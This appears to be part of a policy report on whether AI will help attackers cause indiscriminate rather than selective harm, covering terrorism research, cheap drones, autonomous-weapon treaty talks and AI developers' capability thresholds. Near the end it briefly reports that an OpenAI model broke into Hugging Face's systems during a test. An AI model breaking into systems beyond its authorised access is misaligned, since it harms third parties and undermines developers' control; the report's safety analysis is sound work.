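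Fishman then makes a second argument that seems to contradict the first. Armies have long wanted to hit distant targets accurately. Terrorists mostly haven't been able to, which is one reason they have relied on ambushes and suicide attackers. AI could give them that ability. He thinks AI's main effect on terrorism may be to make attacks more selective, because terrorism usually relies on fairly targeted violence to have a large political effect.

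The argument that terrorists don't need precision is compatible with the argument that precision would be their most important gain from AI, if we treat selectivity as a matter of degree. The attackers Fishman has in mind mostly want to hit a member of a group they hate, but they don't need to hit a particular person. That takes more selectivity than a landmine has and much less than the law of war requires. A weak model might be enough for it, while a small group without any model would have found it hard to do from a distance.

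This makes it harder to predict who gains most from AI. An attacker who will accept any victim needs less capability, but partly for that reason he may already have enough. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 groups have capability spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each gets an AI model that adds 20 points.

| Kind of attack | Capability needed | Groups able to do it before | Groups able to do it with AI |
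|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to anyone | 10 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Harm to chosen targets only | 60 | 400 | 600 |

Harm to anyone remains easier, but AI enables twice as many additional groups to carry out the selective attack as the indiscriminate one. This result depends on the numbers chosen. If the selective attack needed 130 points, no group could manage it with or without the model, which is roughly the position of a government that wants to control an epidemic. The table also counts every group that could attack, whether or not it wants to. Still, a lower minimum for indiscriminate harm doesn't mean that AI will help indiscriminate attackers most.

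Fishman expects attacks of the kind he describes within a few years. He wrote most of the article in late 2024, although it appeared in March 2026, so his forecast may have been based on much weaker models than today's. His experience suggests that terrorists can be slow to adopt new tools. In 2007 he and his colleagues at West Point wondered why al-Qaeda was still using old-fashioned web forums instead of social media. Three years later it was moving to social media in earnest. A group that is slow to adopt a technology may therefore still adopt it later, but the delay may give defenders time.

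Others share at least part of his concern. Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) argues that the US government and AI companies are so worried about weapons of mass destruction that they may neglect likelier forms of terrorism. Broekaret and Clarke, in a paper on the Islamic State, try to keep the threat in proportion by looking at how the group and its supporters adopted earlier technologies, but they still single out open models as a problem that counterterrorism agencies shouldn't overlook.

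Fishman would rather restrict how people use models than how companies train them, and he doesn't want to slow AI development in response. He wants Congress to state that deliberately adapting a model for violence counts as premeditation, and that doing so for a designated terrorist organisation counts as material support. Such laws would probably do little to deter someone already planning a murder, but they could make it easier to prosecute people who help him beforehand, if investigators can find them. Fishman also wants companies that host open models to watch for abuse, but he concedes that this won't stop terrorists from running models on their own machines.

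### Precision has become cheap

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that accurate weapons are no longer limited to rich armies. He and Joshua Schwartz wrote in War on the Rocks in December 2024 that the world has entered an era of "precise mass", in which armed forces can use large numbers of fairly cheap, uncrewed weapons that are also very accurate. For most of the time since the Butt Report, attackers had to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones, but Horowitz thinks that choice is disappearing.

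The prices support him. Iran's best-known attack drone cost an estimated $35,000 when it appeared in 2022 and could fly more than 900 miles. An American equivalent with a range of under 60 miles could cost $120,000. Russia launched about 130 drones of the Iranian type a week at Ukraine in March 2024, and more than 1,100 a week six months later.

Horowitz and Schwartz also point out that even relatively weak groups can get these weapons. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, have attacked ships in the Red Sea with Iranian drones and their own versions of them, costing shipping companies and the US Navy billions of dollars. But the Houthis are weak only compared with states. They govern millions of people, and much of their capability came from Iran, just as the WannaCry attackers relied on a stolen tool. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what a dozen people could do alone.

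Cheap precision weapons narrow the gap between indiscriminate and targeted harm because they lower the cost of hitting a chosen place. They help less when the attacker has to know who is there. The Houthis said they were choosing ships linked to Israel and its allies, but in February 2024 they hit the *Star Iris*, which was carrying corn to Iran. The weapons hit the ship they were aimed at, but the Houthis had apparently chosen the wrong one.

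Accurate weapons can also serve indiscriminate aims. Russia has repeatedly used drones against Ukrainian cities and civilian infrastructure. Precision gives an attacker more choice of targets, but the attacker still decides how many people to spare. A drone strike on its intended building is not evidence that the attacker wanted to spare the people inside.

The remaining obstacle to discriminating harm is therefore mostly a lack of information. An attacker who wants to hit a well-known building at night when it's empty needs little information, while one who wants to kill a few fighters living among civilians needs a lot. AI could help by sorting through records and images, but the simulated game suggests that errors will persist wherever targets and non-targets look alike. Claims about how AI changes "targeting" often fail to separate reaching a target from recognising one, and AI may help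 much more with reaching it.

### The treaty talks and the landmine ban

The rules that states are negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons would apply mainly to armies, which at least say they want to avoid hitting civilians. The 128 countries that have ratified the convention act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

After three years of work, the group of experts adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The chair called the result "monumental", but Austria said that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute. The meeting's transcript, filed under the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also records Russia's position that existing law is enough and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does to civilians.

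Russia's second point deserves an answer, whatever its motives. If autonomous weapons became better than frightened soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, banning them could lead to more civilian deaths. Published tests don't come close to showing that they are better, and better recognition would help civilians only if commanders chose to use it for that purpose.

At the decisive conference in Geneva that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations on rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in support of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The conference ended on Saturday 21 November with a promise to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but no commitment to make it binding.

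Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and he blames the United States as well as Russia. The UN's disarmament chief called the outcome a significant achievement, though she accepted that others might view it less favorably. The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

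People who want to cause indiscriminate harm don't intend to obey the law of war, so even a strong treaty would restrain them only indirectly, if at all. Under the experts' draft of December 2025, states should not make or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully. If states kept to such a rule, fewer of those weapons would be available to steal, buy or copy. The rule wouldn't cover weapons that an army can use lawfully, even if a terrorist could use them against anyone.

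The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines shows that states can outlaw a weapon that does not select its targets, and that they may later change their minds. Many of Russia's neighbours joined the treaty in the 2000s and 2010s but began to reconsider after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice of withdrawal in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, and each withdrawal took effect six months later. Lebanon has since joined, so the treaty now binds 162 countries, down from 166 at the start of December 2025.

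Ukraine says it has suspended the Mine Ban Treaty during the war, a step that Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) calls unlawful. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce new mines, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Russia and the United States never joined the treaty.

These withdrawals are some evidence against Fishman's view that imprecision restrains states more than terrorists. Five democracies that could afford more selective weapons decided they also wanted one that can't tell targets apart. They still care who gets hurt, but a country that mines its own border can choose the place, warn its citizens and keep a map, and it expects that anyone who crosses in wartime will be an enemy soldier. That may no longer be true when the war ends and people come home, as they did in Syria.

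## Who wants indiscriminate harm, and why they are few

Many attackers choose their victims even when hitting anyone would be easier. Even the countries that are going back to landmines try to limit who steps on them. The number of indiscriminate attacks therefore depends on how many people want that kind of harm as well as on how many can do it. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) start from the same assumption about AI in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, that somebody has to carry out the misuse.

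### Reasons to be selective

Groups that depend on the public have the most to lose from killing at random, since massacres can push civilians towards the other side, as Kalyvas argued. The political scientist Jason Lyall reports in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) that only 5% of rebel attacks inside Chechnya between 2000 and 2005 directly targeted civilians. But in 2004 fighters sent by Shamil Basayev, one of the rebels' main commanders, took more than 1,000 hostages at a school in Beslan, in nearby North Ossetia, and more than 330 people died. The rebels' restraint seems to have covered mainly the people they lived among. Lyall expects even less restraint from groups that hold together by sharing loot.

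Retaliation deters attackers who have something to lose. After al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Afghanistan and overthrew the government that had sheltered the group. A lone attacker who expects to die and has no base or organisation gives his enemies little to retaliate against.

Indiscriminate attacks can also kill the attacker's own supporters. In 2005 the US government published a letter in which al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, warned the head of its Iraqi branch that ordinary Muslims would not accept the branch's filmed killings of hostages, and questioned its attacks on Shia mosques. The branch called the letter a fake, but if it was real, even a group that had recently committed mass murder worried about killing the wrong people.

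Sometimes the message of an attack depends on who the victim is. Rebels who shoot a tax collector warn others not to collect taxes, but if they shoot a random passer-by, nobody knows what to stop doing. A man who hates one religion would count the deaths of people who share his own faith as a failure. Fishman expects terrorists to want AI partly because most of them prefer fairly targeted violence.

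However, an attacker who wants to spread fear may prefer indiscriminate harm, at least among people whose support he doesn't need. A bomb on a commuter train suggests to every passenger that the government can't protect them, and an attack only on judges might frighten them less.

### An audience or a death toll

Brian Jenkins, who joined the American think tank RAND in 1972, saw terrorism as theatre. Modern Diplomacy's *Brian Jenkins* (2025) quotes his best-known line, "Terrorists want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead". He came up with it while considering whether terrorists would use nuclear weapons. He thought the word "nuclear" frightened people so much that a hoax was the more likely threat.

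Jenkins's line is about the scale of attacks, not how selective terrorists want to be. A group can get an audience by killing three strangers in a café or by assassinating a minister. If he was right, we should expect fewer very large attacks, but not necessarily fewer indiscriminate ones.

The September 11 attacks were hard to reconcile with Jenkins's view, and he later revised it, writing that many terrorists now wanted a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead. Cottee (2021) similarly argues that Osama bin Laden wanted both to murder vast numbers of people and to create a spectacle for the whole world. Nacos (2003), in *The Terrorist Calculus behind 9-11*, notes that bin Laden repeatedly spoke of the attacks as if they had succeeded. She thinks most terrorists weigh the benefits of an attack against its drawbacks. If she is right, an attack that appears to have worked gives other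 groups a reason to copy it.

The hijackers did choose the World Trade Center and the Pentagon for what those buildings stood for, though. The attack was still indiscriminate about people, because the hijackers didn't care which office workers were inside.

Terrorists may now have less need to kill on that scale to get attention. DFRLab's *How the internet changed the dynamics of terrorism after 9/11* (2021) argues that frequent, novel attacks gain more attention on social media than deadly ones. Between 2014 and 2017, the Islamic State became prominent abroad through dozens of mostly small attacks, including some it had little to do with. Less than ten years after September 11, bin Laden's own movement was losing interest in him, and he couldn't understand why.

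This gives some support to Jenkins's original view, but the Islamic State also massacred thousands of people in Iraq and Syria. A group that can get attention with small attacks may still want mass killing for other reasons, such as wiping out a religious minority.

### Does indiscriminate violence pay?

If indiscriminate violence never worked, attackers with practical goals would eventually give it up, leaving only those who wanted the harm itself. Siroky and Dzutsati say that scholars and strategists generally consider selective violence more effective. Lyall doubted the evidence that indiscriminate violence backfires, because much of it comes from people who joined the rebels after an attack. Researchers rarely hear from people who considered joining but were too frightened.

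He gives the example of Liakhovo, a Russian village that German troops destroyed in 1941. The number of partisan bands in the surrounding region then rose from 39 to 74. That rise doesn't prove the reprisal backfired, because without a similar village that the Germans left alone, nobody can tell how many of the new bands would have formed anyway.

Lyall made that comparison in Chechnya, using records he collected of 159 Russian artillery strikes on or near populated places between 2000 and 2005. One base, which fired 71% of the shells in his sample, had a doctrine of shelling at random times without any sign of the enemy. Most of the fire from the other base came from drunken soldiers or accidents. Because the Russians weren't aiming at the most rebellious villages, differences in what happened afterwards were more likely to result from the shelling itself.

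The Russians hit 73 places and left alone 74 others within range. Lyall matched each strike with an unshelled place that was similar in population, poverty, terrain, recent rebel attacks and several other factors. He then compared rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. In the shelled villages, the average fell from 2.11 attacks to 1.50. In the matched villages, it fell from 2.15 to 2.05. The extra drop in the shelled villages was 0.51 attacks, or about 24% of their earlier level.

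Lyall estimates that the shelling prevented about 81 rebel attacks and saved the lives of about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen, with a plausible range of 25 to 120 lives. The same strikes killed at least 265 residents. On these figures, the shelling killed almost four villagers for each soldier or militiaman it saved, so it was worthwhile only to a commander who gave those villagers' lives little weight.

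This is good evidence that random shelling can reduce attacks for three months. It doesn't show that shelling works better than selective violence, because the comparison was with villages that Russia didn't shell. Some revenge may also have come later or in other places, though Lyall notes that most rebels were organised by village and rarely raided far from home. Russia was also far stronger than its enemy, and Kalyvas too thought massacres could succeed in that situation.

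Yuri Zhukov, another political scientist, found that the amount of violence matters. Inkstick Media's *A Desert Called Peace* describes his study of 35,130 incidents of government violence and 9,451 of rebel violence in Chechnya between May 2000 and March 2012. The table gives his results for an average locality.

| Government operations in a month | Rebel attacks in the following month |
|---|---|
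| None | Fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 18 |
| 250 | Fewer than 1 |

Moderate repression made the rebels more active, while extreme repression defeated them by inflicting losses faster than they could replace them. Zhukov found the same pattern in data from 71 other countries. He concludes that "violence is a substitute for information", and that a government with good secret police can suppress a rebellion with less violence.

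Zhukov's results seem to conflict with Lyall's, because attacks fell after a single barrage, which is hardly extreme repression. But they could both be right, because they measured different things. Lyall measured the effect of adding a barrage in a country where Russian forces were already arresting and killing many people, while Zhukov measured the total amount of government violence in each place, whether or not it was selective.

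Neither result gives small groups much reason to kill indiscriminately for political ends. Only a government or a large army could carry out 250 operations a month in one locality. If the same pattern holds for violence by small groups, which is very uncertain, they can do enough to provoke people but not enough to subdue them. Most attackers who benefit from indiscriminate violence are therefore probably strong states, which already have plenty of capability.

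### The apocalyptic residual

Someone who wants destruction for its own sake does not care whether violence achieves any other goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Their motives might include ideological hatred, revenge, nihilism, extortion, delusion or curiosity about what would happen. He argues that people's characters and circumstances vary so much that, for almost any act, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of people will choose it.

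That makes it plausible that the fraction is above zero, but doesn't establish its size. Some of these motives also fit indiscriminate harm better than others. A nihilist may not care who dies, while an extortionist wants money and might prefer that nobody dies.

Few known groups clearly want indiscriminate harm. Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example, and Bostrom adds that al-Qaeda also sought biological and nuclear weapons. But al-Qaeda had political aims and supporters to lose. In 2025 the FBI began using the term "nihilistic violent extremists" for people who hate society at large and want to make it collapse through indiscriminate chaos. Even an attacker of this kind may care where he attacks. Someone who attacks his former workplace may not mind which colleagues he hits, but attacking a stranger's workplace might not satisfy him.

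How much danger comes from the few people who want indiscriminate harm depends on the technology available to them. Bostrom imagines a world in which any five moderately skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. He thinks most cities would survive. If such a team could instead release a disease that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed. A technology therefore threatens civilisation if it makes moderate harm extremely easy to cause, or if it makes extreme harm even moderately easy.

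### Willing and able

Let N be the number of people in the world, w the share who are willing to cause a certain kind of harm and a the share who are able to. If willingness and ability are unrelated, the expected number of people who are both is

N × w × a

Suppose, for illustration, that one person in 10 million is willing to cause indiscriminate harm. Out of about 8 billion people, that is 800. If one person in 1,000 is able to cause it, we should expect 0.8 people who are both willing and able. If one in 100 is able, we should expect eight.

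| Share of people who are able | Expected number willing and able | Chance that there is at least one | The same chance with half as many willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08 | 8% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8 | 55% | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 99.97% | 98% |

Halving the number of people willing to cause indiscriminate harm nearly halves the chance that anyone is both willing and able when ability is rare, but makes almost no difference to that chance when ability is common. Programmes that turn people away from violence would save lives in either case, but they could much more reliably prevent a catastrophe that needs only one attacker while few people are able to cause it.

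People willing to cause indiscriminate harm are probably less likely than others to be able to. Amodei thinks that people with the skill to cause a plague tend to have careers and a lot to lose. Suppose one person in 1,000 is able overall, but only one in 10,000 of those who are willing. The expected number of people who are both willing and able is then 0.08. If an AI model made one person in 100 able, whatever their character or training, that number would rise to eight. The expected number of potential attackers would have grown a hundredfold, though ability in the general population had grown only tenfold.

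These calculations count individuals, but some attacks need a team. In a country of 70 million people, one in 10 million is seven people, who would have to find each other without alerting the police. A cult avoids this problem by recruiting people who aren't yet willing to kill and persuading them over several years. An AI model that replaced some of the teammates would help a lone attacker more than it would help a cult.

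### What unused software flaws can show

Cybersecurity offers a rough way to compare what attackers could do with what they do. Companies and researchers publish the software flaws they find in a numbered public list. In the first ten and a half months of 2026 they added more than 100,000, over twice as many as in all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with the help of AI. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the company's count as 100,222, against 1,363 flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, or about 1.4%.

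These figures don't show that attackers chose to leave the other 98.6% alone, since many flaws are minor. Over 90% of the reports that one widely used open-source project received in recent years were below its two highest severity levels. An attacker who already has one way into a network may not need another, and some exploitation goes unnoticed. Exploitation also often starts late, and Garrity (2026) warns in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that attackers may begin using a flaw months or years after its publication.

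The percentage of flaws that attackers exploit is unreliable. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, doesn't calculate it, partly because more organisations can now register flaws, which increases the total but not the number exploited. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* reports that attackers used only 1% of that year's new flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives a higher figure of 1.9% for the first half of 2025, because it compares all newly exploited flaws, including old ones, with newly published ones. On that measure, the share fell to 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

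A steady share of a fast-growing total also means more exploitation. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. If its November count used the same method, attackers started using another 868 in the next four and a half months, more than twice the earlier monthly rate. Google's researchers, who count far fewer, found 141 in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The median time between publication and known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. But Garrity found that the number of flaws exploited within a month of publication had stayed at about 200.

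These figures also count flaws rather than harm, and attackers can use one flaw against hundreds of thousands of computers, as happened with WannaCry. Most people who exploit flaws presumably want money or information, so we can learn very little from the figures about the few who might want indiscriminate damage.

The counts suggest that attackers have enough flaws to exploit and that something else limits them, such as time, skill, profit or willingness, but we can't tell which from the counts alone. The SolarWinds case is better evidence of restraint, because the spies exploited only a tiny fraction of the organisations they could already enter. But they wanted to stay hidden, and someone who wanted chaos might have attacked every organisation they could enter.

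### Ability or desire

Uri Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that lack of ability has limited mass-casualty attacks more than lack of desire. He says that anyone can want to kill many people, but planning and carrying out such an attack takes knowledge. Klempner works for Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, so he has an interest in the threat being taken seriously. If he is right, the small number of past attacks is poor evidence that few people are willing, because many may have wanted to attack and been unable to.

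Aum's failures support him on the most destructive weapons, and ability has probably been the main limit on mass killing. But almost any adult could already injure a stranger, and very few try, so willingness must be the main limit on crude violence. We can't use the number of crude attacks to estimate how many people would kill millions, since someone who would stab a stranger might be horrified by a plague.

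Klempner also says that each time the effort needed to advance a plot doubles, roughly half of the would-be attackers drop out. The general idea is plausible, though people are unlikely to follow the rule exactly. Under this rule, if 800 people would go through with a certain plan, only about 100 would go through with one that took eight times the effort. An AI model that cut the effort of the harder plan to a quarter would raise that number to 400.

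Willingness therefore depends partly on ability, so the formula above, which treats w and a as separate, may understate the effect of AI. A model could enable people who are already determined and also keep others from giving up. The rule would also make indiscriminate attacks more common than selective ones among people who would accept either. For example, if sparing bystanders took four times the effort, only a quarter as many people would complete the plan.

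The economist Robin Hanson was sceptical that small groups were becoming more dangerous. In a reply to Bostrom, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, germs, hacking or several other threats. His reply predates today's AI models, but it is still a fair challenge to anyone sure that the danger has been growing for decades.

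For very rare attacks, though, a lack of visible change is weak evidence that the danger hasn't grown. In the invented example, if the expected number of people both willing and able rose tenfold, from 0.08 to 0.8, there would still be a 45% chance that no such person existed, and so no attack to record.

Governments can influence people's willingness to cause harm as well as their ability. Anderljung and Hazell suggest making AI misuse easier to trace and punishing those responsible, which should discourage people who fear prison but would do little to stop someone who expects to die. They think restrictions on AI capabilities are justified when other measures aren't enough, the possible harm is great and the restriction can be narrow. They worry mainly that such restrictions may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. If only 800 people in the world wanted to cause mass death, almost everyone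 who ran into a restriction would be harmless.

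## What company and legal thresholds say about targets

Most people who run into an AI restriction are harmless, so developers try to reserve the strictest safeguards for models that could do exceptional harm. They identify these models with capability thresholds, which often imply who would be using the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published thresholds, and California and New York have defined the harm that developers must plan for. Nearly all of these definitions are based on the scale of harm, not on who suffers it. But OpenAI's top level for cyberattacks also depends on how well protected the target is, which matters much more to an attacker who has chosen a target than to one who hasn't.

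### OpenAI's two cyber levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, for each danger the company tracks most closely. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model at High, and during development as well for a model at Critical. Both levels concern severe harm, which for OpenAI means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

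A model reaches High for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

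| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| How well protected the targets are | Reasonably well, or not specified | Well |
| What the human does | Less of the work that limits large operations | At most, sets a goal |
| What OpenAI fears | Far more attacks of existing kinds | A catastrophe caused by one actor, for example by hacking military or industrial systems |

High describes a capability that Herley's Carl would want, because he makes money from volume. A model could reach it by finding useful flaws in poorly protected software, since the second route to High has no requirement about protection. Critical seems more useful to an attacker with a particular target in mind. Both routes to it require hardened systems, and an attacker who gives a model a goal such as shutting down a certain factory has already chosen a victim.

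The definitions don't explain where "reasonably hardened" ends and "hardened" begins, so a lot depends on OpenAI's judgement.

### The Astra finding

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that an unreleased model called Astra had done so well in tests that the company could no longer rule out Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first model to meet the Critical threshold.

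The main published evidence comes from expert-led tests in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. One browser and one operating system aren't obviously "many" critical systems, although OpenAI says it based its conclusion on the investigation as a whole. Later results make the finding easier to believe. GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor, solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber test in all 12 runs with its safeguards off, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

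OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's release on 3 September. At first, the company gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities, with wider access for defenders to follow.

Under its framework, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it didn't halt everything. It had already paused some training for two weeks after another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August. By September it had decided Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI could argue that it had by then specified the safeguards a Critical model needs, but the 2025 framework doesn't contain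 that standard, so outsiders can't easily check.

A new version of OpenAI's framework might settle this. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching levels that the company had mostly imagined in 2023. The rewrite doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026, and OpenAI's assessment of its November models still used the old levels. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), quotes the assessment's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical weapons.

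### Who the biological thresholds describe

The biological thresholds describe the attacker in much more detail. The main ones are in OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models.

| Threshold | Who would be using the model | What it would help them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
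| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do all the work through connected equipment | Create a highly dangerous new threat, or, with no human involved, a known one |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Obtain and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities | Develop and use a new weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 |
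| Google, tracked level | People with low to medium resources | Carry out an attack that does significant but not severe harm |
| Google, critical level | People with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |

None of these thresholds requires the attacker to hit chosen people or spare anyone else. If the weapon was dangerous enough, a group that wanted to infect only its enemies would count the same as one that would infect anyone.

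The three companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI's High level uses the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023, and Google's baseline is no generative AI at all. A fixed baseline prevents danger from building up unnoticed over a series of small increases. If each of eight successive models makes an attack 20% more likely to succeed than the model before it, the eighth makes success more than four times as likely as it was at the start.

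#### Anthropic's two thresholds

In version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, the lower threshold concerns people who lack expertise. A model reaches the higher threshold if it can replace a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a team that already has money and trained staff would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic (2026) says it adopted this wording in May to match the threshold more closely to the danger it was worried about.

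Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, the company judged that the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. In May 2025, Anthropic first introduced the protections it now uses at the lower threshold, for Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them.

When a model reaches a threshold, Anthropic no longer commits to doing everything it thinks would be necessary. Its policy separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. At the lower threshold, it plans to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include filters and tests of whether users can get around them. It recommends that every developer also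 make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

#### Google's new level

In April 2026, Google introduced a tracked level for attacks that do less damage than those at its critical level but are carried out by people with the same resources. This could matter for indiscriminate attackers, because a small group might never cause a pandemic but could still make hundreds of people ill. Google doesn't say how many deaths would make an attack "significant" or "severe", so we can't tell whether a case like the 2001 anthrax letters would count.

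Google has one critical level for cyberattacks and no tracked level. A model reaches the critical level if it helps enough with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale. This definition specifies neither an attacker nor a target, so it avoids OpenAI's problem with the word "hardened", but it is so general that two careful people could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks.

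### What the laws count

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition doesn't depend on who the victims are or whether the attacker chose them.

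New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the minimum at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It too counts victims whether or not the attacker chose them.

These definitions specify harm, not capability. California requires each large developer to set its own thresholds for whether a model could cause such harm. A company could therefore accept the law's definition and still base its thresholds on the wrong kind of attacker.

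California also limits which incidents count. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped human control, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder. If a criminal closely supervises a model during a cyberattack, the attack may fall outside the definition even if it does billions of dollars of damage. An attack is more likely to be covered if the attacker lets the model choose the victims than if they direct every step.

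OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with California's law, uses the thresholds of 50 deaths and $1 billion. OpenAI therefore has two definitions of severe harm, and the other one's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars is at least 200 times as high. The table compares both definitions with some of the attacks described earlier. None of those attacks involved an advanced AI model, so only their size is relevant.

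| Event | Harm | More than California's minimum? | Severe under OpenAI's 2025 framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Nearly 3,000 deaths | Yes | Yes |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 deaths and 17 other infections | No | No |
| Beslan school siege, 2004 | More than 330 deaths | Yes | No |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion | Possibly | No |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About $10 billion | Probably | No |

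The entries for the cyberattacks are uncertain because California counts property damage, while the published estimates include other losses.

A cyberattack would have to be at least 20 times as costly as NotPetya to meet OpenAI's older definition. That may help explain why the company defined its Critical level around hardened and critical systems, since attacks on poorly protected computers have never come close to that much damage. But that choice is harder to justify under the newer definition, because one or two attacks have probably already passed $1 billion.

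The newer framework sets a much lower bar for harm, but its capability levels are mostly unchanged. It has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the top two match the earlier High and Critical levels almost word for word. Tier 2 adds that the model gives substantial help to "small organizations", which makes the attacker clearer. Tier 1 is new, but it covers help with known methods, and its examples include campaigns against several organisations at once. WannaCry's operators used a published tool against a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. If a model helped someone do the same today, that help might count only as Tier 1.

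### Autonomous weapons are missing

None of the three companies has a threshold for autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. Besides biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, OpenAI closely tracks AI that improves itself, and Google has categories for manipulation, AI research and models that escape human control. OpenAI is also studying other dangers, including nuclear weapons and models that copy themselves, but not autonomous weapons.

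Anthropic comes closest, with a threshold for AI that can automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. It lists weapons development and robotics as examples of research that could threaten international security, but it currently tests only for AI research. The threshold also concerns how quickly a large organisation could invent weapons, whereas Fishman worries that a terrorist could fit an existing model to a cheap drone.

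Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is immediate or impossible to undo. A drone attack on a crowd would be plausible and its harm immediate, but it would probably kill dozens of people, not thousands. It would therefore not count as severe, even if the attacker didn't care whom he killed.

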